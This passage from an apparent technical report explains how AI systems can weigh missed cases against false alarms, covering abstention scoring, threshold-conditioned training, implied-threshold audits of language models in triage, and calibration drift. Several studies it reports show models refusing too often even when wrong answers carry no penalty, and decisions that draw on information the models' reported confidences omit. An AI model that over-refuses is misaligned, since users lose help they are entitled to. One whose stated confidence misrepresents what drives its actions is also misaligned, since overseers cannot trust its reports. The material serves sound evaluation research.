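Separation assumes that somebody applies the rule correctly. Software can do this easily, but a person given a probability may not. Gans cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists saw an AI system's probabilities and knew that these were well calibrated. Many still overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. The combination worked so badly that the researchers recommended giving many cases either to the AI system alone or to the radiologist alone.

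Gans therefore adds the mental effort of using a prediction, which he assumes rises with the amount of information it contains. Suppose a nurse would gain 10 units of benefit from a detailed probability, but interpreting it takes 12 units of effort, so she ignores it. If a cruder tool with the harm ratio built in gives her 6 units of benefit for 2 units of effort, she will use it and be 4 units better off. Building preferences into training is better when the saved effort outweighs the value of the lost information.

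This result depends on the nurse having to use each tool as supplied. Gans acknowledges that a designer can often train the model without preferences and then simplify what the user sees, for example by showing "send an ambulance" or one of three risk bands. The nurse then gets a simple answer from the better model. It is therefore hard to find a case where weighted training is the only solution, though one might be a hospital that buys a finished product and can change neither its display nor its rule. The argument doesn't apply to a system that sends the ambulance itself.

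### Training from human feedback

Most developers of language models already build preferences in through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and say which is better. The developers train a *reward model* to predict these judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that score well without moving too far from its original behaviour. If r is an answer's reward and λ is the strength of the pull towards the original behaviour, then

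new probability of the answer ∝ original probability × exp(r/λ)

Suppose that before this training, a model is equally likely to recommend an ambulance or a clinic appointment to a caller, and the reward model scores these answers 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. With λ at 0.1, the trained model recommends the ambulance 88% of the time. With λ at 0.02, it does so more than 99.99% of the time. Raters who prefer cautious medical advice can therefore give the model a harm ratio that nobody has written down.

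According to Gans, if the aim is stable and the reward model measures it accurately, training from feedback can only help, because it makes good answers more common. But it also makes the alternatives rare, which is a problem if the aim changes. For example, if the hospital fills up and the clinic becomes the better option, the model with λ at 0.02 will still almost never suggest the clinic. Feedback training can also magnify the errors of a reward model that measures the wrong thing.

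The alternative is to skip feedback training, generate several answers to each question, and use a separate scoring model to pick the one that best fits the current aim. Gans proves that this is better when aims vary and λ is small enough, but the proof compares feedback training with an ideal system that always finds the best possible answer. A real system would need more computation for every extra answer, and a model without feedback training may seldom produce a good one. A reasonable compromise is to use human feedback for qualities that everyone wants, such as clear advice, and keep the harm ratio out of that feedback as far as possible.

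Many language-model products also contain ordinary classifiers, such as a filter that blocks unsafe answers or a router that passes difficult cases to a person. Gans's separation principle applies directly to these. Developers can train the filter to estimate the probability that an answer is unacceptable, set its threshold to reflect the trade-off, and adjust that threshold when the safety policy changes.

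### Stating the penalty in an instruction

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests of language models state the trade-off in the question itself. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

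q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when q is greater than t. So a model that maximises its score will follow the instruction.

This score is net benefit, with answering as the action. A right answer is a true positive and a wrong answer is a false positive. "I don't know" is a missed case if the model would have been right, and a true negative if it would have been wrong. Over n questions, the average score is

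TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

For example, suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right. A second answers only 70 and gets 66 right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a mistake | Model that always answers | Model that sometimes abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.00 | 0.30 |

The top row is ordinary accuracy, which favours the model that always answers. The ranking reverses at a threshold of about 47%. At 90%, always answering is worse than never answering. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

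The thresholds they suggest, from 50% to 90%, are far above the 1% to 20% typical of screening. The formula, t = H/(H + B), is the same, but the relative sizes of the harms are reversed. In screening, a needless test usually does little harm, while a missed cancer can kill. When a model answers a factual question, a false answer can mislead someone who relies on it, while a person told "I don't know" usually just has to look elsewhere. A threshold of 90% means a false answer is nine times worse than withholding a correct one, which is a harm ratio of 1/9.

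A medical AI assistant may need both high and low thresholds. It might have to be 90% sure before it tells a caller "you have a broken rib", but only 5% sure of an emergency before it sends an ambulance. If its developers wrote only "answer when you are at least 90% confident", it might say nothing about a 30% chance of a heart attack. Developers should therefore specify which action each threshold applies to.

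Kalai and colleagues think the penalty for a mistake should ideally reflect the real harm it causes, but that this is impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the application and its users. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds, provided the instruction states them. The developers of a particular application are better placed because they can ask the people affected about the harm and convert their answers into t.

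### Why the first attempt failed

A model can follow such an instruction only if its behaviour changes with t. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train this behaviour directly, using a method they call *explicit risk thresholding*. They gave mathematics problems to a small language model with 4 billion parameters. For each problem, they drew a random threshold between 0 and 1, put it in the prompt with the instruction from Kalai and colleagues, and rewarded the model by the same scoring rule.

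The training didn't work. When Wu and colleagues tested the model on problems from a mathematics competition, it refused about as often, and made about as many mistakes, whatever threshold they stated. It refused too much even at a threshold of 0%, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at 100%. They concluded that mixing so many thresholds had made the training signal too noisy.

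*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific cause. The training used GRPO, a common method that generates a group of answers to each question. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The model learns to produce more of the answers with positive scores and fewer of those with negative scores.

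The division removes the threshold from the signal. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a question, four right and four wrong:

| Threshold | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Signal with division | Signal without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | −0.11 | +1 and −1 | +0.56 and −0.56 |
| 90% | 1 | −9 | +1 and −1 | +5 and −5 |

With division, a mistake has the same effect on training at both thresholds, although the penalty is 81 times larger at 90%. The same happens in any group with only two different rewards. A group in which all the rewards are equal gives no signal. Only groups with a right answer, a wrong answer and an "I don't know" preserve some information about the size of the penalty. He and colleagues found that these groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the number of answers per question from 8 to 16 did not solve the problem.

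### A method that responds to the threshold

He and colleagues call their solution RLEC. It subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation. That creates a new difficulty, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, and a few questions with very high thresholds can dominate the training. They therefore multiply all the rewards for a question by

(1 − t)^b

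and raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. Since the multiplier is the same for every answer to a question, it doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. By the end, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t. This is net benefit multiplied by 1 − t, which puts it on the same scale as the Brier curve.

Both changes mattered. When the researchers restored the division, the model refused about equally often at thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90%. When they fixed b at 1, the model also failed to distinguish between the thresholds, and when they fixed b at 0, its refusal rate fluctuated sharply during training.

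They trained two models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions in mathematics and reading, and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's refusals rose from about 19% to 49% of questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained in three other ways, including explicit risk thresholding, hardly changed. One of these had ordinary training that rewarded only correct answers, so stating the threshold in its prompt was not enough to make it follow the threshold.

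The training had little effect on general ability. When the models had to answer every question, the smaller one got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training, and the larger one got 64.1%, compared with 64.0%.

However, a model can respond to the threshold without meeting it. He and colleagues aim for accuracy of at least t among answered questions. This is a modest aim, because accuracy among answers is above t exactly when net benefit is above zero, the net benefit of a model that never answers. At the 90% threshold, the smaller model fell short. If we pool the questions, it refused 49% and answered 81% of the rest correctly, which means about 41 right answers and 10 wrong ones per 100 questions. That gives a net benefit of about −0.5 per question. Answering every question would have been far worse, at about −3.3, but never answering would have scored zero.

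The larger model came much closer, with accuracy over all the questions together never more than about 1.5 percentage points below the threshold. But results differed greatly between subjects. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, the larger model could answer only 8% of questions correctly, and its accuracy among answers was on average 37 points below the threshold. It had not learned to identify the questions it would get wrong. Developers should test a model on the kind of question it will face, because a good average could come mostly from mathematics.

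All these tests used questions with known answers, and the model could only answer or abstain. The same reward could in principle train a model to dispatch ambulances, with +1 for each emergency reached and −1/19 for each needless trip. It is uncertain whether this would work, because the test results depended heavily on the model's knowledge of the subject. He and colleagues also trained each model only once per setting, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

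### Asking for a confidence and applying the rule outside

A language model can also work with a separate decision rule. After explicit risk thresholding failed, Wu and colleagues trained their model to state a confidence p with each answer, and used software to withhold the answer if p was below t. The model never sees the threshold. To find a suitable reward, they averaged the scores the model would earn over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which gives

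reward = 2p − p² if the answer is right, and −p² if it is wrong

This reward equals one point for a right answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence, so it combines accuracy with the Brier score. The model earns the most by getting the answer right and reporting its true chance of being right.

Compared with answering every question, this model improved its ratio of right to wrong answers on difficult mathematics problems more than GPT-5 did. The log gains were 0.806 and 0.207, or factors of about 2.2 and 1.2 if the logarithms are natural. The small model had an advantage because the test resembled its training. But on factual questions, which it had not trained on, its confidence was about as well calibrated as that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it answered far fewer of them correctly. Training can apparently improve a model's estimates of its own reliability without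 improving its knowledge of the subject.

The approach extends to longer answers, in which some claims may be much less certain than others. Wu and colleagues also trained the model to give a confidence for each claim. They propose highlighting the claims that fall below the threshold rather than deleting them, because later steps depend on earlier ones and the remaining answer would often make no sense.

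He et al. compared RLEC with a similar method, RLCR, in which the model also states a confidence and software applies the threshold. They scored both by net benefit multiplied by 1 − t, averaged over thresholds from 0% to 90%. Neither method was clearly better. RLCR scored slightly higher with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214), and RLEC scored slightly higher with the larger one (0.261 against 0.236). Having the model state a confidence lets developers check the probabilities for calibration, correct them and record them alongside each decision.

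The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, which is too coarse for screening, although nothing in its instructions required this. A helpline using such a model would make the same decisions at a threshold of 1% as at 5%, even though these correspond to harm ratios of 99 and 19. RLEC responded to thresholds one percentage point apart, at least on competition mathematics. If the helpline wants to keep the rule outside the model, it needs a more finely graded probability than the model states. Wu and colleagues found that one promising source is the *critic*, a second network that some training methods use to predict whether an answer will earn a reward. Its predictions are on a continuous scale, and they compared well with the stated confidence in the tests.

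## Checking that an AI system's decisions match the stated trade-off

Verification means comparing the stated threshold with the system's implied threshold, the one that best explains its decisions. The helpline's managers have stated a threshold of 5%, or a harm ratio of 19. If the model reports a probability and ordinary software applies the cut-off, they can check the decisions for callers who scored close to 5%. If a language model decides whether to send an ambulance, they have to infer its threshold from many decisions and check the assumptions behind that inference.

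### Callers near the cut-off

The managers can use the system's log to check that the software sent an ambulance to every caller who scored at least 5% and to nobody else. The log is not enough to check whether a score of 5% means a 5% risk, so they also need to follow up the callers who scored close to 5% and count the emergencies. About 5% of those callers should have had one. If 10% did, the helpline's real harm ratio is nine.

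To measure this share to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the managers need

cases needed = 1.96² × t × (1 − t) / d²

Confirming 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 callers, and the harm ratio could then still be anywhere from 16 to 24. If the margin is always a fifth of the threshold, as it is here, the formula reduces to about 96 times the harm ratio. Low thresholds are therefore much harder to confirm:

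| Threshold | Harm ratio | Margin (percentage points) | Cases needed near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.2 | 9,500 |
| 5% | 19 | 1 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 9 | 2 | 860 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 380 |

If one caller in 50 scores between 4% and 6%, the helpline needs about 90,000 calls to find 1,800 such callers. The managers need far fewer calls to detect large errors. Among 200 callers near the cut-off, they should expect about ten emergencies. If the true risk were 10%, they would expect 20, and they would detect the error roughly four times in five.

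The check works only if the helpline learns what happened to the callers it kept at home. Hospital records will show some of the missed emergencies, but the helpline may have to phone a random sample of the other callers. The check is also harder when a system predicts something that the action prevents, such as a heart attack in the next ten years. Treated patients will then have fewer heart attacks than the model predicted, even if it was right about their risk without treatment, so the evaluator should rely on untreated patients just below the cut-off.

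An overall share of 5% can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half the callers near the cut-off are over 70, and 8% of these older callers have an emergency, compared with 2% of the younger ones. The helpline is then using a harm ratio of about 12 for older callers and 49 for younger ones, though nobody chose either ratio. The managers should repeat the check for each group they are concerned about, but each group needs as many cases as the original check.

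### Choosing a cut-off when the probabilities are wrong

The best response to miscalibration is to correct the probabilities, but a new service may not have recorded enough outcomes to do so. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, work out which cut-off to use when all we know is how large the errors could be. They choose the cut-off with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret here is the net benefit lost compared with the best cut-off in hindsight.

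Suppose the helpline's probabilities could be wrong by up to eight percentage points in either direction. A caller with a score of 4% could then have a true risk of anything from 0% to 12%. The harm of a wrong decision grows with the distance between the true risk and the 5% threshold. Keeping this caller at home could be wrong by seven points and sending an ambulance by only five, so the helpline should send one. For a caller with a score of 2%, the two possible mistakes are equally large, so the cut-off should be 2%. If a is the largest possible error, the rule for low thresholds is

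cut-off = 2t − a, when a is between t and 2t

The cut-off stays at t if the errors are smaller than t, and the system should act on everyone if they are larger than 2t. The rule is more drastic when we know only the average error. At a threshold of 5%, the system should then act on nearly everyone if the average error is above 5.3 points.

This is mainly a theoretical result, with one small test on 2,159 patients with brain injuries, of whom 23% died within six months. The model was badly calibrated for patients who had been short of oxygen, and at some thresholds using it was worse than using no model. Choosing cut-offs that allowed for an average error of 20 points removed this harm. But when the researchers trained models on more data, a large allowance for error reduced net benefit. A cautious cut-off is therefore best as a stopgap until the service can correct its probabilities. The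 helpline should also tell its evaluators about the adjustment, because a system with a stated threshold of 5% and a cut-off of 2% would otherwise seem to fail the check.

### Inferring a harm ratio from decisions

A language model that simply answers "send an ambulance" has no cut-off to inspect. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, infer one by asking the model two questions about each case, in separate conversations. The first asks for the probability that the patient has the condition, and the second asks for a decision. The researchers then look for the harms that best explain the decisions, given the probabilities. Because no model is perfectly consistent, they fit a curve instead of a sharp cut-off. With two possible actions, the curve is

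chance of acting = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (p − t)))

where p is the reported probability, t is the probability at which the model acts half the time, and k measures how sharply its behaviour changes there. For example, a model might send an ambulance to 20% of the callers to whom it gives a probability of 2%, half of those at 4% and 80% of those at 6%. Its implied threshold is 4%, and its harm ratio is 24.

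This ratio describes the model's decisions in terms of its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the model sends an ambulance when it estimates at least a 20% chance of an emergency, but only 5% of the callers it scores at 20% have one. Its implied harm ratio is 4 when calculated from its own estimate and 19 when calculated from the actual rate of emergencies among those callers. The helpline's managers should care about the second figure, though the first helps them find out what to fix.

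Asking the model what ratio it uses is a poor substitute for this procedure. Yamin and colleagues tested four model configurations on diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision. The table gives the share of decisions that each ratio reproduced when combined with the model's probabilities.

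| Model | Ratio the model reported | Ratio fitted to its decisions | Fitted ratio, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |

The fitted ratios had an advantage because the researchers tested them on the same decisions they had used to fit them, but that can hardly explain a gap of 58 points. The models' stated ratios mostly gave missed cases more weight than their decisions did. The hospital doctors in the clot study showed the opposite pattern, since their stated threshold implied a lower harm ratio than their prescribing did.

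The last column shows that decisions were more consistent when the prompt included the probability, but including it also changed the implied ratios. Some models that had deferred almost every case became more decisive when given a probability. An evaluator should therefore include the probability only if the deployed system's prompt will include it too.

### Frontier models in emergency triage

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the written cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues had used to test ChatGPT Health. Each case came in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race, sex and obstacles to getting care, and whether the text contained a potentially misleading cue. Some additional textbook cases brought the total to 1,248 versions. One patient was a 58-year-old former smoker who had passed red urine once, without pain, and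 felt fine.

The researchers tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three families: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4. They ran each model at three levels of reasoning before answering, for 18 configurations in total. Each configuration gave the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, separately, a yes-or-no decision. The researchers then asked for the decision again with each of seven harm ratios in the prompt, from 1/100 to 100.

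When the prompt stated no ratio, the implied ratios ranged from a moderate to a strong priority on avoiding missed emergencies. (The paper shows them in a chart without printing the values.) They differed between models and between reasoning settings of the same model, so a hospital that turned down the reasoning to save money could change its triage policy by accident. When the prompt did state a ratio, the response depended on the model:

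| Configurations | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 at every setting; GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models with reasoning | Implied ratio followed it closely over most of the range |
| Both Claude models at every setting | Implied ratio moved the right way but too little, especially at the extremes |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models with little or no reasoning | Implied ratio stayed high and hardly moved |

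The results were similar when the prompt gave the equivalent probability threshold instead of a ratio. For most configurations, a single threshold reproduced between 80% and 100% of the decisions. This is good evidence that strong models can follow a stated trade-off, but they had a lot of help from the prompt, which listed the loss from each error, described the model as trained in decision analysis, and included an instruction to minimise the expected loss. A model may follow the trade-off less closely if a hospital writes "missing an emergency is much worse than a wasted trip".

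Yamin and colleagues also use the method to explain ChatGPT Health's failures. Their main analysis covers 64 emergencies and 512 other cases. The deployed tool had identified about 48% of the emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the other cases, while the comparison models identified 94% to 100% and wrongly referred 12% to 28%. All the models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health, ranked the cases well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. Yamin and colleagues therefore attribute much of the tool's poor performance to an unstated preference against referral rather than to a lack of medical knowledge.

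That is probably part of the explanation, but the evidence is limited. The 64 emergencies are versions of only four written cases, so one badly handled case could lower a model's score by 25 points. The researchers also acknowledge that the tool found fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of false alarms, and no change of threshold can close that gap. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times worse than a needless referral, the share of emergencies it referred rose by roughly 50% with no increase in needless referrals. Lowering a threshold normally increases both, so some of the improvement may have come from decisions that followed the model's own probabilities more closely.

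Another difficulty is that a physician who says a patient "needs emergency care" has already weighed the risk of waiting against the trouble of a hospital visit. The main analysis left out 384 versions in which physicians agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether it had to be in an emergency department. A model's "probability of needing emergency care" may also include some weighing of harms, and applying a harm ratio to it would then count those harms twice. Asking for the probability of a specific event, such as a heart attack or death within two days, would avoid this.

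Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital can work around this by reviewing a modest sample of its own cases and choosing the cut-off that gives the least total harm at its stated ratio. The sample should contain the hospital's usual mix of patients. Emergencies made up 11% of the cases in the main analysis and 51% in a second analysis that included uncertain cases. A cut-off chosen on a sample like the second would probably be too low for a service where emergencies are rare.

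### Rewording the trade-off

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse in a similar test. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen and two Llama models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was HIGH or LOW. The researchers stated 11 harm ratios, from 1/20 to 20, in three wordings. The original wording referred to the "cost of a false negative", while one alternative described a missed diagnosis as a given number of times "more serious than an unnecessary alert".

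They measured how strongly each model favoured HIGH over LOW from the probabilities it assigned to each word. A model should move towards HIGH when a missed case goes from twice to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and towards LOW when a false alarm goes from twice to 20 times as bad as a missed case. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed both tests. These were the two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, with the original wording. Both models failed with every alternative wording. With one of them, Qwen-2.5-32B moved towards LOW when a missed case became worse. Most of the combinations that failed responded mainly to the size of the number, regardless of which error it described.

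The researchers could also recover each patient's risk from the models' internal activity, about as accurately as conventional prediction models can (AUC of about 0.83). They could also tell from this activity which error the prompt described as worse. The models therefore encoded both facts but usually failed to combine them correctly. The second finding is weaker because the prompts used different words for the two errors, and the activity may simply have reflected those words.

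The two studies are compatible. The open-weight models are older, and they had to answer in one word without reasoning first, much like the triage configurations that ignored the stated ratio. The diabetes question may also have been confusing. A woman is no more likely to have diabetes when missing it would do more harm, so a model could reasonably give the same answer whatever the ratio. The triage prompt was about an action, for which the harm ratio is clearly relevant.

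The diabetes test checks the direction and order of a model's responses but not their size, so passing it would not have shown that a model used the right ratio. With the original wording, describing a missed case as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of twice as bad, roughly doubled the odds that Llama-3.1-70B would answer HIGH. Liu and colleagues do not say whether that increase is too large or too small. They also recommend reporting how each model behaves when no ratio is stated, because these defaults also differed between models. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 93% of the women who developed diabetes and 53% of the others, compared with 98% and 72% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

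### Whether the reported probability explains the decision

The fitted ratio is meaningful only if the model's decisions depend on something close to the probability it reports. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tests this by checking whether the decisions contain information about the outcome that the reported probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives two groups of callers the same 5% probability of an emergency but sends ambulances only to the first group, and more people in that group turn out to have one. The model must have used something about those callers that its 5% did not reflect.

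The researchers ran this test on the same four models and four diagnoses as their other study. In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained information about the patient's true condition that the reported probabilities did not. Using the decision along with the probability to predict that condition, instead of the probability alone, reduced the error by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for the others. Recalibrating the probabilities did not remove the effect. A second test checked whether models moved towards a positive diagnosis as their reported probability rose. Only one combination, Llama 4 Scout on fever, clearly failed it.

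These results suggest that a strong model's reported probability explains most of its behaviour, but neither test can show that the probability is on the right scale. A model that always reported half the probability it acts on would pass both tests, because the reported figure would contain the same information and rise at the same time. If the model acted once its real probability reached 10%, but reported 5%, the fitted harm ratio would be 19 instead of nine. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* shows that random errors of about 10% in the probabilities barely change the fitted ratios. A consistent distortion does not average out in the same way, and only a comparison with real outcomes can reveal it.

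Changing a model's confidence and seeing whether its decisions change would give stronger evidence that confidence drives them. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using multiple-choice questions that models could decline to answer. They first measured how confident each model was when it had to answer. GPT-4o's confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would later decline than the question's difficulty. It declined half the time when its confidence was 77%, which implies that it treated a wrong answer as about 3.3 times worse than withholding a right one. The prompt had told it that "it's better to be safe than sorry", so this ratio is not a neutral default.

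The researchers then found a pattern of internal activity in another model, Gemma 3 27B, that distinguished confident answers from hesitant ones, and they added or subtracted this pattern while the model worked. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence the most and 7.0% when they raised it the most. About two-thirds of the effect came from changes in confidence and a quarter from changes in how the model used its confidence.

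This is the best available evidence that confidence causes decisions, but it comes from only one model. The researchers found the pattern by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to declining with questions on which it only slightly preferred answering. The pattern may therefore partly represent a tendency to decline, and adding or removing that tendency would change the number of refusals even if the model did not use its confidence to decide.

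The study also shows that a model can have more than one kind of confidence. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers and by asking the model how sure it was. The two measures correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped to predict refusals even after accounting for the other. An evaluator could therefore get a different implied threshold for the same model from each measure. It is best to use the measure that will be available after deployment and to check it against outcomes.

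Telling these models which threshold to use worked imperfectly, as it did with the models trained to follow explicit confidence targets. At a stated threshold of 46%, GPT-4o still declined half the time when it was 80% confident. Under the same prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions at stated thresholds below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues therefore tested 20 rewordings, most of which worked much better, and used the most effective one. With that wording, Gemma always declined at a threshold of 100%. Their choice was reasonable because they were studying whether models can use confidence. An evaluator who did the same would overstate how closely the system follows a stated threshold, unless the deployed system used exactly that wording.

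### Skill that looks like preference

A system that sends many ambulances may give more weight to missed emergencies, or it may be worse at telling which callers have one. Suppose 6% of callers have an emergency and two calibrated models both use a threshold of 5%. The first cannot tell the callers apart, so it estimates a 6% risk for everyone and sends an ambulance to all of them. The second estimates a 21% risk for a quarter of the callers and 1% for the rest, and sends an ambulance only to that quarter. The two models have the same harm ratio, even though the first sends four times as many ambulances.

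Economists have found this pattern among radiologists. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu analysed more than four million potential cases of pneumonia, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Chan reports in *Selection with Skills* that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also had more missed cases among the patients they cleared. If radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in how much they worried about missed cases, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss it less often. A radiologist who flags more patients and still misses more must therefore be worse at reading the images.

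Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions. SIEPR attributes nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases to skill. The researchers' model suggests that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, and that less skilled radiologists respond by diagnosing pneumonia on weaker signs. This can be the right response even if all radiologists have the same harm ratio, because a radiologist who cannot confidently rule out pneumonia has to treat more of the doubtful images as positive.

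A hospital that misread this difference as excessive caution might tell the less skilled radiologists to diagnose less often, which would make them miss even more cases. The same could happen with an AI system if its developers raised its threshold when it needed better information. Fitting the threshold to the model's reported probabilities largely avoids this mistake, because both models in the example above would have a fitted threshold consistent with 5%. This fails if the probabilities leave out much of the model's information. An evaluator should therefore also report how well the model distinguishes the cases, and check both false alarms and missed cases before attributing a difference to preferences.

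### From written cases to real callers

No study has yet shown that a harm ratio inferred from written cases predicts how a deployed clinical system behaves. The triage study came closest, but ChatGPT Health had changed by the time of that study, and OpenAI had not published the instructions and safeguards of the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested. The published decisions of that version most closely matched those of GPT-5-mini with medium or high reasoning, which supports reports that it used that model. But the triage researchers could not determine how much of its behaviour came from the model and how much from what OpenAI had built around it.

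Written cases also present the facts more neatly than real callers do. A real caller may forget to mention chest pain, and a good system would ask about it. Its effective threshold then depends partly on when it stops asking questions, which a single yes-or-no answer cannot measure. The helpline could get better evidence by running the complete system silently on every real call while staff continue to decide whom to send. The system would record a probability and a decision for each call, and managers would later compare these with the outcomes.

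Test results can also mislead when the mix of cases differs from the clinic's. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, tested three models on 200 written cases of fever based on patients at Nigerian clinics, half of them emergencies. When missed emergencies carried a very high penalty, referring every patient immediately was the best policy, with an average penalty of 0.70 compared with 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Referring everyone would have a much higher average penalty in a clinic where emergencies are rare.

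### What a verification report should contain

A report on the helpline's system should let a reader judge whether its decisions fit a harm ratio of 19, and find the cause if they do not. It needs the following:

1. The stated threshold and harm ratio, the action they apply to, the exact instructions the system received, the model version and the reasoning setting.
2. The implied threshold measured against real outcomes, with its margin of error and the number of cases near the cut-off. For a language model, the report should add the threshold implied by its own probabilities and the share of decisions that this threshold reproduces.
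3. The implied thresholds when the instructions state a higher ratio, a lower one and none at all, and when they express the same ratio in several wordings. The report should include the wordings that failed.
4. The system's AUC, and its net benefit at the stated threshold compared with sending everyone and sending no one.
5. Separate results for the main groups of callers, or a statement that there were too few cases to check.
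6. The source of the cases, the share that were emergencies, who decided which ones were, and how the tested system differed from the deployed one.

The managers should decide before the test how large a discrepancy they will accept. They might accept any implied harm ratio from 15 to 25, since their stakeholders disagreed by much more than that. If the margin of error extends beyond those limits, the result should be reported as inconclusive, along with the number of additional cases needed to settle it.

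## How thresholds go out of date after deployment

A threshold can stop fitting people's values after launch even if the software doesn't change. *Threshold drift* is a growing gap between the threshold in use and the one stakeholders would now choose, or between the threshold's stated and actual meaning.

Suppose the helpline has used its 5% threshold for two years, and ambulance crews now complain of too many needless trips. The complaint could have any of four causes, each with its own remedy:

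| Cause | What to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model has come to overstate risk | How many callers near 5% turn out to have an emergency | Recalibrate the model |
| An ambulance does less good, or more harm, than it used to | Current evidence on outcomes with and without an ambulance | Recalculate the threshold |
| People mind needless trips more than they did | Their answers to the original questions, asked again | Agree on a new threshold |
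| Someone lowered the cut-off, or a software update did | Settings, version history and overrides | Restore the cut-off, or approve the change openly |

### When the probabilities shift

If a model comes to overstate risk twofold, a service that acts at a displayed risk of 10% is acting at a true risk of 5%. The harm ratio implied by its threshold has moved from 9 to 19, though nobody has changed their view of how harmful either error is. Raising the threshold to 20% would hide the problem until someone corrected the model, and the ratio would then drop to 4. It is better to recalibrate the probabilities and leave the threshold at 10%.

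Something similar happened with statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs that help prevent heart attacks and strokes. American doctors long used a model called the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimates a person's risk over ten years, to decide whom to treat. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model overestimated present-day risk by 40% to 80%. If the error was similar at all levels of risk, patients at the official threshold of 7.5% had a real risk of 4.2% to 5.4%. Doctors who followed the guideline were therefore using a harm ratio of about 18 to 23, when the stated threshold implied 12.

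In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced new equations, called PREVENT, based on data from more than three million adults. An analysis that Spitz and colleagues cite found that using PREVENT with the old 7.5% threshold would have made about 14.3 million fewer people eligible for statins. Recalibration restores the stated threshold, but people who are used to the one applied in practice can feel that the policy has changed. An organisation should ask its stakeholders which threshold they want before recalibrating.

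Wynants and colleagues note that a change in prevalence alone does not change the threshold if the model stays perfectly calibrated. Suppose 200 of the helpline's 1,000 callers have a 21% risk and 800 have a 1% risk, so 50 emergencies are expected. In a bad winter, 450 have a 21% risk and 550 have a 1% risk, so 100 are expected. The helpline now sends 450 ambulances instead of 200, but sending one to a caller at 21% is as worthwhile as before. The threshold should rise only if the extra trips leave other callers waiting.

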